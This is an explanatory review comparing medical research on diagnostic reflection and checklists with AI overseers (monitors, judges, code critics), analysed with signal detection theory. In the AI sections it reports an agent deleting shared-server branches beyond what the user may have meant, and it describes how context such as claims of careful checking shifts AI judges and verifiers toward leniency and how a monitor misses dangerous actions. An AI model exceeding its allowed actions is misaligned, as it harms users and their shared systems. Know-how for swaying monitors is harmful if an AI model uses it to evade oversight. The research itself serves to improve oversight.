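# When prompted deliberation helps AI overseers catch errors: evidence from medical diagnosis and from AI monitors, judges and critics

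## What is prompted deliberation, and how do we tell whether it helps?

Prompted deliberation is any instruction to think more before giving a final verdict. A teaching hospital might tell its residents to slow down, or to review a first diagnosis before committing to it. An engineer might add "reason step by step" to the prompt of a language model that checks code. Medical researchers have tested such instructions on physicians for about two decades, with mixed results. AI developers now give similar instructions to models that check other models' work.

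The instructions differ in how much they specify. "Be careful" specifies almost nothing. *Structured reflection* is a fixed procedure for re-examining a first answer by listing the evidence for it, the evidence against it and the alternatives before making a final choice. A *content checklist* lists specific things to look for in the case, such as a torn aorta when a patient has chest pain. A *process checklist* lists general reminders about how to think, such as "what else could this be?"

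The case for prompted deliberation rests on a distinction from psychology. Dual-process theories divide thinking into Type 1, which is fast, automatic and effortless, and Type 2, which is slow, conscious and laborious. Type 1 thinking works by association. For example, a dermatologist sees a rash, and a diagnosis comes to mind because the rash resembles earlier ones. Type 2 thinking works through the case in working memory, feature by feature. If most mistakes come from Type 1 and Type 2 exists to correct them, then telling people to slow down ought to help. But working memory is small and easily overloaded, and analysis can't supply a fact the thinker never learned, so researchers still dispute what causes most diagnostic errors. The analogy with language models is looser still. A model that answers at once looks like Type 1 thinking, and one that first writes out its reasoning looks like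 Type 2, but this resemblance is not evidence that the models' errors have the same causes as human errors.

### Monitors, judges and critics

An *overseer* is a system or person that checks another's work for errors. A language model overseer usually does one of three jobs.

A *monitor* flags bad outputs or actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands on a user's computer, and in manual mode it asks the user to approve them. Users approve 93% of the requests, and many stop paying close attention. In "auto mode", a second model acts as the monitor and approves or blocks each risky action instead. Auto mode is now the default on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent began deleting branches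 on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. The monitor's task is to block that command.

A *judge* scores work or decides whether to accept it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models judge restaurant recommendations. In one item, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. An assistant recommends one, and the judge reads seven excerpts from customer reviews, then accepts or rejects the recommendation. In the flawed version, one excerpt complains about an $80 meal for two at the recommended restaurant, so the judge should reject the recommendation.

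A *critic* describes the faults it finds. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such critic, OpenAI's code reviewer, which reads a proposed change to a program and comments on the bugs. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

### Prompting a model to reason

A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. If the model writes out reasoning before its verdict, called a *chain of thought*, the verdict depends partly on that reasoning. In 2022 researchers showed that prompting models for intermediate steps improved their answers on complex tasks. Developers then trained models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to write a chain of thought by default.

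Comparing the same model with *reasoning on* and *reasoning off* requires different methods for different models. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) asked ordinary models to write a reasoning section before classifying a text as safe or unsafe. For models that reason by default, they placed an empty reasoning block at the start of the output, so that the model went straight to its verdict. The two comparisons are not quite equivalent, because the first tests the effect of adding an instruction, while the second tests the effect of removing something the model's training relied on. Telling a reasoning model to "think carefully" only adds to deliberation that would have happened anyway.

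### Catch rates, false alarms and thresholds

An overseer's *catch rate* is the share of errors that it flags, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of sound items that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since an overseer that flags everything has a perfect catch rate.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human observers, explains how catching errors and raising false alarms are connected. Suppose that every item gives the overseer some evidence that something is wrong. Flawed items mostly give more than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. The overseer flags an item when this evidence exceeds a certain level, called the *threshold*. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. *Discrimination* is how well the overseer separates flawed from sound items, whatever its threshold.

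The usual measure of discrimination is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to language models deciding when to act:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The result is the distance between the average flawed item and the average sound item, in units of the spread within each group. The threshold for flagging is c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]. A higher c means the overseer is more reluctant to flag an item.

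Suppose overseer A catches 80% of errors with 5% false alarms, and overseer B catches 90% with 10%. They discriminate almost equally well, since d′ is about 2.5 for A (0.84 + 1.64) and about 2.6 for B (1.28 + 1.28). If A lowered its threshold until it raised false alarms on 10% of sound items, it would catch about 89% of errors. B is therefore roughly equivalent to A with a lower threshold (c is 0.4 for A and 0 for B).

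An overseer can therefore give very inaccurate verdicts while discriminating quite well. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked four commercial models whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Claude Opus 4.6 had written some of the messages, and with every version of the prompt it identified at most 14% of its own messages as AI-written. Yet its confidence ratings ranked AI messages above human ones in 69% to 90% of pairs, depending on the prompt, where guessing would give 50%. The ratings contained much of the information needed to tell the messages apart, but the model's threshold for calling a message AI-written was in the wrong place.

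Prompts easily shift a model's threshold for reporting errors. By changing the guidelines given to OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues could move it from reporting only the most critical bugs to reporting as many findings as possible, which meant more false alarms but fewer missed bugs. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had models check step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. A strong instruction to be lenient cut one model's false alarm rate by 14 percentage points, and a strong instruction to be strict raised another's by 12.

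Their main experiment shows that a threshold can move without an instruction to move it. Before the model checked a solution, the experimenters added to its context a finished episode in which it had checked and repaired a different solution. Across three models and five wordings of the instruction, the threshold shifted toward leniency in all 15 combinations, and 13 of those shifts remained significant after correction for multiple testing. No change in discrimination (d′) did. The threshold accounted for most of the change, though the test for d′ was only half as sensitive and could have missed a small gain.

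Something similar happened to the restaurant judges. Chen and colleagues kept the recommendation and the reviews fixed and attached longer and longer accounts of how carefully the assistant had checked its choice. The judges' accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the judges had got worse at telling good recommendations from bad. But d′ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7, while the false alarm rate on good recommendations went from 39% to 60%. (The judges caught nearly every error throughout, which makes d′ hard to estimate precisely. The rise in false alarms doesn't depend on it.)

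Deliberation can change both discrimination (d′) and the threshold (c) at once, as Anthropic's monitor illustrates. The monitor first answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is to block, it looks at the same input again, with only the final instruction changed to ask for careful reasoning. The first pass alone wrongly blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of a set of real dangerous ones. With the second pass, the monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% and misses 17%. These rates give a d′ of about 2.9 before and 3.6 after, while c rises from roughly −0.1 to 0.8, so the threshold rose a lot and discrimination probably improved too. The improvement in discrimination is uncertain because the dangerous set has only 52 actions, and because the two instructions differ in how cautious they tell the model to be as well as in whether they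 ask for reasoning.

The formula for d′ also assumes that flawed and sound items have the same spread. When they don't, d′ can change just because the threshold moved. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) deals with this by using confidence ratings, with each level serving as a possible threshold. Plotting the catch rate against the false alarm rate at every level gives a curve, and the area under it measures discrimination with no assumption about spread. Another remedy is to compare overseers at the same false alarm rate. Chegini and colleagues did this at 1%, where reasoning cut one safety classifier's catch rate from 40.0% to 13.8%.

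*Calibration* is how closely an overseer's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated overseer is right in nine out of ten of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence. Confidence may be a number in the model's output, or one that researchers calculate from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible verdicts. Confidence is useful because a person can re-check the verdicts where it is low. It could not be used this way with Qwen3-Next-80B, one of Chen and colleagues' judges, whose average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a good recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. For Gemma-3-27B the averages were 75.6 and 91.3, a gap wide enough to help a person choose which verdicts to re-check.

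### How common are the errors?

Whether a lower threshold is worth having depends on how many errors there are to find. Researchers often build test sets in which about half of the items are flawed. In real use errors may be rare. The same two overseers, A and B, look very different in the two settings:

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 10% |
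| Accuracy when half the items are flawed | 87.5% | 90% |
| Errors caught among 10,000 items with 100 errors | 80 | 90 |
| False alarms among those 10,000 items | 495 | 990 |
| Accuracy on those 10,000 items | 94.9% | 90% |

B scores higher than A on the balanced test. Among the 10,000 items, B finds 10 more errors than A but raises 495 more false alarms. One in twelve of B's flags is right, compared with one in seven of A's. Accuracy is also a poor guide here, because an overseer that never flagged anything would score 99%.

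Whether B is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. On the balanced test, B is preferable as long as a missed error is more than half as harmful as a false alarm. In the realistic setting, a missed error has to be about 50 times as harmful. Some errors, such as leaking a company's passwords, surely are, but a typo in a comment isn't worth even one needless interruption. Trębacz and colleagues weigh a possible bug report in the same way. They multiply the chance that it is right by what it would save, then subtract the cost of having a person check it and the chance that it is wrong times the damage a false alarm does.

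Balanced tests therefore overstate the benefit of any prompt that makes an overseer more suspicious. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which concerns AI assessment of damaged buildings, points out that when a test set contains many unsafe buildings, a lower threshold for calling a building unsafe can raise accuracy even if the AI gets no better, or gets worse, at telling safe buildings from unsafe ones. Deployed monitors, by contrast, review mostly acceptable actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot in which OpenAI's coding agent took 10,000 actions. A monitor reviewed the 720 that reached outside the agent's restricted workspace and denied 7.

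### Repairs and spoiled answers

Comparing an overseer's verdicts before and after deliberation gives another way to see what the extra thinking does. Some first answers are wrong, and deliberation corrects a share of them, the *repair rate* r. Other first answers are right, and deliberation ruins a share of those, the *spoil rate* s. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers. After deliberation, the right answers are the ones that were right and survived, a(1 − s), plus the ones that were wrong and got repaired, (1 − a)r. Adding the two gives

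final accuracy = a + (1 − a)r − as

Deliberation raises accuracy only if (1 − a)r > a·s, or equivalently, if r/s > a/(1 − a). When half of first answers are right, the repair rate only has to exceed the spoil rate. When 90% are right, it has to be more than nine times the spoil rate, because there are nine right answers that could be spoiled for every wrong one that could be repaired. Since r can't exceed 100%, a spoil rate above one in nine makes a net gain impossible at that accuracy.

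*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) divides self-correction by language models into keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones. In Reitich's *Correction and Corruption* (2026), Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after reading a worked solution to each by another model, Mistral. It fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers (40%) but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones (27%), so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Because it started with more than five times as many right answers as wrong ones, its accuracy could rise only if it fixed wrong answers at more than five times the rate it spoiled right ones. With the roles reversed, Mistral fixed 80% of its wrong answers and spoiled 6% of its right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

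That experiment supplied outside help, which is more than an instruction to think again. Reitich also reworks an older result in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems, and the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 started with only nine wrong answers, so it corrected at most nine and spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones. A researcher can find the exact numbers only by recording each answer before and after the review.

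Several rounds of deliberation can still lower accuracy. If the repair rate r and the spoil rate s stay the same from round to round, accuracy on a question moves toward r/(r + s), a limit that follows from the equations in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025). With a repair rate of 40% and a spoil rate of 10%, the limit is 80%, so more rounds help an overseer that starts at 60% but hurt one that starts at 90%.

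An overseer's "answer" is its verdict, and a spoiled verdict is either a false alarm or a missed error. The accuracy formula gives both the same weight, so it is safer to apply it to sound and flawed items separately. Suppose overseer A's first verdict is right on 80% of flawed items and 95% of sound ones. Deliberation raises A's catch rate only if it is more than four times as likely to repair a wrong verdict on a flawed item as to spoil a right one. It lowers A's false alarm rate only if the same ratio for sound items is more than 19.

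## Do slowing down and reflecting correct wrong diagnoses?

The simplest instruction to deliberate is to slow down. Norman, Sherbino and colleagues tested it in *The etiology of diagnostic errors* (2014) on second-year residents (doctors in specialist training) who had just taken part of Canada's medical licensing examination. The residents diagnosed 20 internal medicine cases on a computer. The researchers told 96 of them to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and the other 108 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group spent longer on each case, 89 seconds compared with 69, but was almost no more accurate. It got 45.0% of diagnoses right and the quick group 44.5%, a gap of one-tenth of a case in a set of 20.

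The researchers didn't assign residents to the two groups at random, although the paper's subtitle calls this a controlled trial. They gave the quick instruction to everyone tested in 2010 and the careful one to everyone tested in 2011. If the 2011 residents were slightly weaker, that could have hidden a benefit, and so could chance. With about 100 residents in each group and 20 cases each, a rough calculation puts the margin of error at around 3 percentage points either way. The experiment therefore can't exclude a small benefit from slowing down, but it makes a large one unlikely.

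### Why are slow diagnoses more often wrong?

In both of Norman's groups, wrong diagnoses took an average of 17 seconds longer than right ones. Sherbino, Dore and colleagues (2012), in *The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy*, had already seen the same pattern in 75 Canadian medical graduates who diagnosed 25 written cases. The correlation between time and accuracy was −0.54. It was negative for 23 of the 25 cases individually, and it remained negative when the researchers controlled for the graduates' examination scores. (The two teams had several members in common and both recruited people after the 2010 sitting of the same examination, so these may not be independent results.)

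A later experiment at two Dutch medical centres and one American one tested whether right answers come faster simply because better doctors are faster. Each of 117 residents diagnosed eight cases, and the researchers compared each resident's times for right and wrong answers. Right answers still came about 14 seconds sooner.

It is tempting to conclude that slowing down is useless, or even harmful. But these are correlations, and the difficulty of the cases could produce them, because a hard case both takes longer and is more likely to defeat the doctor. Suppose a resident sees ten easy cases and ten hard ones, first working quickly and then taking 20 seconds more over each case:

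| | Ten easy cases | Ten hard cases | Average time for right answers | Average time for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working quickly | 8 right, 60 seconds each | 2 right, 100 seconds each | 68 seconds | 92 seconds |
| Working slowly | 9 right, 80 seconds each | 3 right, 120 seconds each | 90 seconds | 115 seconds |

Slowing down raises the number of cases this resident gets right from 10 to 12. Yet at either speed, the resident's wrong answers take more than 20 seconds longer than the right ones.

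Comparing doctors on the same case, or one doctor across several cases, doesn't remove the problem, because a case can be hard for one doctor and easy for another. For 19 of Sherbino's 25 cases, graduates with more experience of the disease were more accurate, and people probably also recognise a familiar disease faster. The researchers who compared each resident's own cases doubted that difficulty explained everything, because the residents were poor judges of their own accuracy. But a doctor can spend longer on a puzzling case without knowing that the answer is wrong. These residents also rated the cases they got wrong about 9 points more complex on a 100-point scale.

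The correlation reverses on other tasks. *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback* covers 12,400 simulated cases completed by 1,066 medical students. The students spent an average of 9.0 minutes on the patient's history when they reached the right diagnosis and 6.2 minutes when they didn't. They had to look for the evidence themselves, so they could learn more facts by spending longer, whereas a written case gives every reader the same facts.

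To find out whether deliberation helps people or language models, researchers have to change how much they deliberate and compare their answers. If a model's worst verdicts follow its longest chains of thought, that may only be because hard items lead to both.

### Structured reflection, step by step

Norman's careful group had an instruction but no procedure. Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt, who study medical education in Rotterdam, developed a much more specific alternative that they call deliberate reflection. It is the structured reflection on which most of the medical evidence rests. Mamede and Schmidt (2023), in *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*, set out the steps:

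1. Read the case and write down a first diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that count against it.
4. List the findings one would expect if it were right but which are missing from the case.
5. Name another diagnosis to consider if the first is wrong, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. Do the same for any further alternatives.
6. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and make a final choice.

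Their example is a 48-year-old man who suddenly started coughing and struggling for breath while climbing the stairs. He had had two similar attacks in the previous month, each of which passed within hours. He had smoked 30 cigarettes a day for about 20 years but had stopped three years earlier. A fourth-year medical student considered three diagnoses, and part of the student's analysis looked like this:

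| | Asthma | Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | Blood clot in the lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings for | Wheezing; attacks follow exercise and then pass | Long-time smoker; middle-aged | Breathlessness; tight chest |
| Findings against | Late onset; no allergies | Symptoms come and go | Clear chest X-ray; normal neck veins |
| Expected but missing | Prolonged breathing out | Persistent cough; phlegm | Coughing up blood; a recent period of immobility |
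| Final rank | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In steps 3 and 4, the doctor has to deal with facts that the first diagnosis leaves unexplained. The doctor considers alternatives afterwards, so that those facts can bring them to mind. But the procedure adds no medical knowledge, so a student who doesn't know that chronic obstructive pulmonary disease usually causes a persistent cough won't notice that the cough is missing.

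### Early experiments on complex and misleading cases

*Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses* (Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte, 2008) reports an experiment in which 42 residents in northeastern Brazil diagnosed 16 cases, some simple and some complex. Each resident diagnosed some cases of each kind by pattern recognition and others by reflection. Reflection had no statistically significant effect across all the cases combined, but it improved accuracy on the complex ones and made no difference on the simple ones. This difference between complex and simple cases was only just significant (F = 4.48, corresponding to p ≈ 0.04), so the experiment would be weak evidence on its own.

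A follow-up, *Conscious thought beats deliberation without attention in diagnostic decision-making* (2010), compared resident doctors with medical students. According to Mamede and Schmidt, reflection raised the residents' accuracy on complex cases by more than 35% relative to their intuitive diagnoses, but again did not help them on simple cases. Reflection helped the students on simple cases, but on complex ones they did worse than with intuition. Mamede and Schmidt conclude that reflection helps when a case is hard for the person but still within their knowledge.

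Mamede's group then tried to create errors on purpose, so that they could see whether reflection removed them. *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010) concerns *availability bias*, the tendency to think something likely because it comes easily to mind. The experiment had three phases:

- In phase 1, 36 residents in Rotterdam judged diagnoses that the researchers had supplied for six cases.
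- In phase 2, the residents diagnosed eight new cases quickly. Four of these resembled cases from phase 1 but had different diagnoses.
- In phase 3, the residents diagnosed those four look-alike cases again, using structured reflection.

The 18 second-year residents showed availability bias. They scored 1.55 out of 4 on the look-alikes and 2.19 on the other cases, and they gave the diagnosis from phase 1 twice as often when they had recently seen it as when they hadn't. Reflection raised their look-alike score to 2.03, recovering three-quarters of the gap. The 18 first-year residents did better on the look-alikes (2.03) than on the other cases (1.42), so they had no such bias to correct, but reflection still raised their look-alike score to 2.31. The improvement across both groups was significant (p = 0.006). Because residents without the bias also improved, reflection probably had a more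 general effect than undoing availability bias.

*Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* tested the influence of a Wikipedia article. Thirty-eight residents read about one of two diseases, then six hours later diagnosed eight cases in what seemed to be an unrelated study. Their average score was 0.56 out of 1 on cases that resembled the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases that resembled the other one. Mamede and Schmidt report that reflection brought accuracy back to the level of residents who hadn't read the misleading article.

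These experiments show that reflection can correct errors, but not how well it would work if people used it routinely. The researchers had the residents revisit the cases that were designed to mislead. Someone working on a ward, or checking an AI agent's actions, doesn't know in advance which first impressions are wrong. Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), which covered the availability experiment, quoted an editorial in which two physicians at Tufts Medical Center objected that the researchers had ignored the extra time reflection takes.

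Availability bias isn't always easy to induce. The experiment that compared 117 residents with themselves used a similar setup and failed to induce it. But Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and de Faria, in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, induced it in 91 Brazilian residents. After seeing one case of a disease, residents who hadn't done a protective exercise were twice as likely as those who had to wrongly diagnose a similar-looking patient with that disease.

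Abandoning a wrong diagnosis is also easier than finding the right one. In another experiment, residents read cases that came with a referring doctor's incorrect diagnosis. They endorsed it in 25.9% of cases at first and in 17.6% after reflection, but their final diagnoses were no more accurate than a control group's. A doctor who has to name the disease gains little from such a change, but an overseer who only had to reject the referring doctor's diagnosis would have done better after reflecting.

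### Think Twice

By 2017 the evidence seemed to favour specific instructions over general ones. Mamede and Schmidt (2017) reviewed the literature in *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis* and concluded that reflection helped most when the instructions confronted physicians with evidence from the case. Other forms of reflection had given contradictory results. But the studies differed in many ways besides their instructions, so the next step was to compare several kinds of reflection in one experiment.

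Mamede, Hautz and colleagues (2020), in *Think Twice*, did this with 167 physicians in Bern who had just sat the Swiss certification examination in internal medicine and had about five years of practice on average. Each physician diagnosed eight written cases, chosen because residents in earlier studies had found them hard. For each case, the physicians first wrote down the most likely diagnosis as fast as they could without sacrificing accuracy. They then saw the same case again and gave a final diagnosis. The researchers had randomly assigned them to four groups, which differed only in what they had to do during this second look. Two specialists who didn't know the physicians' groups scored each diagnosis 0, 0.5 or 1.

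| Task during the second look | First score | Final score | Length of second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further instruction | 0.21 | 0.23 | 79 seconds |
| List findings for the first diagnosis | 0.24 | 0.31 | 108 seconds |
| List findings against it | 0.22 | 0.26 | 117 seconds |
| List findings for and against it | 0.19 | 0.25 | 129 seconds |
| All physicians | 0.22 | 0.26 | 108 seconds |

The overall gain was statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small, at about one more correct diagnosis for every 40 minutes that physicians spent on second looks. The group that looked only for supporting evidence gained the most, though the differences between the groups were not significant (p = 0.15). The researchers had expected a search for contradicting evidence to help most, since people tend to look for support for what they already believe.

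The data don't fully support Mamede and colleagues' conclusion that simply returning to the case was enough to improve accuracy. The four groups had about 40 physicians each, and the gains ranged from 0.02 to 0.07, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the instructions. The group with no further instruction gained the least, and the significant result is for all four groups together. The experiment does cast doubt on the idea that listing contrary evidence is the essential part of reflection. None of the groups had to work through alternative diagnoses, as the full procedure requires. In the earlier experiments, that procedure took 5 to 7 minutes a case and produced larger gains.

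The formula for repaired and spoiled answers shows how little the second look did. Treating the average scores as proportions of right answers, the first answers had an accuracy (a) of 0.22 and the final ones 0.26. The repair rate r and the spoil rate s must therefore satisfy

0.78r − 0.22s = 0.04

The researchers report only the average scores, so r and s could take many values. If the second look spoiled no right answers, it repaired about 5% of the wrong ones. If it spoiled 10% of the right answers, it repaired about 8% of the wrong ones, and if it spoiled 20%, it repaired about 11%. Unless the second look spoiled a large share of the right answers, it left about nine in ten wrong diagnoses uncorrected. The second-year residents in the availability experiment must have repaired at least 20% of their wrong answers to the look-alike cases, but they used the full procedure, and many of their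 errors came from a trap rather than from ignorance.

Choosing hard cases also made it easy for a second look to raise accuracy, so the gain may not carry over to ordinary cases. With only 22% of first answers right, accuracy rises as long as the repair rate is more than 0.28 times the spoil rate. Suppose the true repair rate were 8% and the true spoil rate 10%. On cases where 90% of first answers were right, the same rates would lower accuracy to about 82%. The rates probably wouldn't stay the same, because a doctor who recognises a textbook case has little reason to abandon the diagnosis. That would fit the 2008 experiment, in which reflection neither helped nor hurt on simple cases.

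### Was the first answer just too hasty?

In many of these experiments, the researchers told people to give their first answer quickly. Reflection may therefore have corrected only errors caused by rushing, which doctors working at a normal pace would not have made. The physicians in *Think Twice* also knew, at least after the first case, that they would get a second attempt, so some may have put less effort into their first answers.

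Two findings cast some doubt on whether haste explains the whole gain. Physicians in *Think Twice* spent an average of 145 seconds on a first diagnosis, longer than on the second look and much longer than Norman's careful group spent on a case. And in Norman's experiment, residents told to be quick were about as accurate as those told to be careful. If hurrying reduces accuracy so little, a second look can't restore much. On the other hand, physicians in *Think Twice* who took longer over their first diagnoses were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.23), as one would expect if time did matter. The two experiments used different cases and doctors, so neither argument is conclusive.

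Mamede and colleagues suggest that reviewing a diagnosis differs from making it carefully the first time, because people who are asked to review look for mistakes. Researchers could test this by giving one group four minutes to make a single careful diagnosis and another group the same four minutes, split between a first diagnosis and a review. Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether the gain in *Think Twice* came from the review or the extra time.

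Experiments on language models can have the same problem. If the first verdict comes from a prompt that forbids reasoning, an improvement after reflection may only show that the prompt made the first verdict worse. A fair test would compare reflection with the model's normal way of working.

### When reflection backfires

Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, are among the few researchers who counted right answers that became wrong as well as wrong answers that became right. They randomly divided 186 fourth- and fifth-year medical students in Dublin into three groups and gave each student four written cases, including appendicitis and colon cancer. The control group wrote down the first diagnosis that came to mind. The other two groups also started with a first diagnosis, but then listed evidence for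 and against it, did the same for two alternatives in one group and six in the other, and chose a final answer.

The control group got 47% of cases right. Students who used the short version of the reflection procedure went from 49% right on their first diagnoses to 42% on their final ones, and those who used the long version went from 45% to 41%. Neither version produced a noticeable benefit, even though the cases were hard enough to leave plenty of room for one. The three groups' final scores did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that reflection does harm either.

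The two reflecting groups corrected 30 wrong diagnoses and abandoned 40 right ones. Lambe and colleagues say that these 70 changes were 17% of the cases, which implies about 410 cases in total. With 47% of the first answers right, the repair rate was about 14% and the spoil rate about 21%. At that starting accuracy, the repair rate would have had to be at least 0.89 times the spoil rate to avoid a loss, and it was only about 0.67 times as high. (These rates are approximate, since the average scores fell by somewhat more than the counts imply.)

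The students often thought of the right diagnosis but didn't choose it. The correct answer was among the diagnoses a student listed in about 70% of cases. Comparing this figure with the first-answer scores suggests that reflection brought up the right diagnosis for the first time in roughly a quarter of all cases. Students switched to it in only about three in ten of those cases. They lacked the ability to tell which diagnosis fitted best, and the longer version of the procedure didn't give it to them. That version asked for six alternatives, but students came up with only three on average, and they were no more likely to list the right answer than students who had to name two.

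Lambe and colleagues had also worried that struggling to think of alternatives might make students more confident in their first diagnosis. They found no sign of this. Confidence changed very little, and by about the same amount with the short and long versions.

They offer two explanations for the null result. Beginners may already work analytically when asked for a first impression, so reflection adds little. The cases, though difficult, also weren't structurally complex, since no patient had a second disease. Lack of knowledge would also explain the result, and would fit the earlier finding that reflection made students worse on complex cases. But students can sometimes benefit. Mamede and Schmidt report that reflection made final-year students more accurate at diagnosing skin lesions in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa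 Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019).

Experienced clinicians don't always benefit either. Mamede and Schmidt describe an experiment by Jonathan Ilgen and colleagues with almost 400 clinicians from emergency and internal medicine departments. Some of the clinicians named the three most likely diagnoses and then listed the features of the case that each one did and didn't explain, but this did not make them more accurate. Mamede and Schmidt reply that Ilgen's clinicians had to produce all three diagnoses at the start, whereas in their own procedure each alternative arises from evidence that the previous diagnosis doesn't explain. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but they proposed it after seeing the result. It also doesn't explain the result of Lambe's experiment, where students examined the evidence for their first diagnosis before considering alternatives.

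### How large is the average benefit?

Two meta-analyses find a modest average benefit. Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019), in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, estimate the effect of guided reflection at 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) combines 29 experiments with 2,732 participants. Its estimate is 0.20 (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29) after excluding three experiments that trained participants to use the tool beforehand.

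Both numbers are *standardised mean differences*. Each is the difference between the average scores with and without the intervention, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. The 2022 estimate uses Hedges' g, a version with a small correction for experiments with few participants. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.20 would move an average doctor from the 50th percentile of unaided doctors to the 58th, and an effect of 0.38 would move that doctor to the 65th.

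The same standardised effect can mean quite different numbers of extra correct diagnoses, depending on how much scores vary between people. In *Think Twice*, the confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 0.16, so an effect of 0.20 would be about one extra correct diagnosis in 30 cases, and 0.38 would be about one in 16. The gain in *Think Twice* was between 0.25 and 0.3 standard deviations. In Lambe and colleagues' control group, the standard deviation was 0.26, partly because a score based on only four cases is noisy. There, an effect of 0.20 would be about one extra correct diagnosis in 20 cases. These effects can't be compared with d′, even though both are measured in standard deviations, because the meta-analyses divide by the variation between people's scores, while d′ divides by the variation in the evidence from one item to the next.

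Several things could explain why one estimate is almost twice the other. Prakash and colleagues pooled only experiments on reflection, while the 2022 analysis combined different kinds of reasoning tools, including checklists. Prakash and colleagues also included no studies after 2016, so they missed Lambe's null result and the small gain in *Think Twice*. Training also matters. In the 2022 analysis, about 70% of the variation between experiments was beyond what chance would produce. Removing the three experiments with training cut this to 38%, so people who practise with a tool probably get different results from first-time users. Some of the gap may also be chance, since the two confidence intervals overlap between 0.23 and 0.29. For an instruction that people receive without any training, the lower estimate is the better guide.

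The 2022 meta-analysis found no features significantly associated with larger improvements. This doesn't contradict the experiments in which reflection helped on complex cases but not on simple ones. A meta-analysis compares whole experiments, and most experimenters choose cases hard enough to produce errors, so there may be too few experiments on easy cases to reveal a difference.

Newer research mostly addresses other questions, and the 2022 figure still appears to be the latest pooled estimate for tools that doctors use while making a diagnosis. Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024), in *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility*, investigate why some doctors resist a misleading first impression when others with similar expertise do not. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational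 approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, combine 54 randomised trials of training against biases, but the trials cover students generally, not medicine.

Almost all the evidence on reflection comes from written cases. Mamede and Schmidt point out that these contain everything a doctor needs for the right diagnosis, while doctors in a clinic have to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Reflection might work better in a clinic if it led doctors to order a missing test, or work worse if it led them to order tests the patient didn't need. A language model judging a fixed piece of text is in this respect more like the doctors in the experiments than doctors in a clinic, because it already has all the evidence it will get.

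## Which diagnostic checklists reduce errors?

Structured reflection relies on what doctors can recall, but a checklist can remind them of something they have forgotten. Content checklists give specific reminders. One for headache lists diseases such as migraine, meningitis and bleeding around the brain, while one for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, lists features to examine, such as heart rate and rhythm. Process checklists contain only general questions, such as "Was I comprehensive?"

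### Lists of possible diagnoses

A Japanese experiment in 2011 and 2012 compared the two kinds directly. It gave 188 medical students five written cases, ranging from a heart problem that felt like stomach pain to a rare hernia. The students wrote down their three likeliest diagnoses for each case, then tried again with one checklist and once more with the other. Some universities used the process checklist first, and others used the content checklist first. The share of correct diagnoses changed as follows:

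| Order of checklists | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process, then content (91 students) | 60% | 62% | 67% |
| Content, then process (97 students) | 53% | 59% | 60% |

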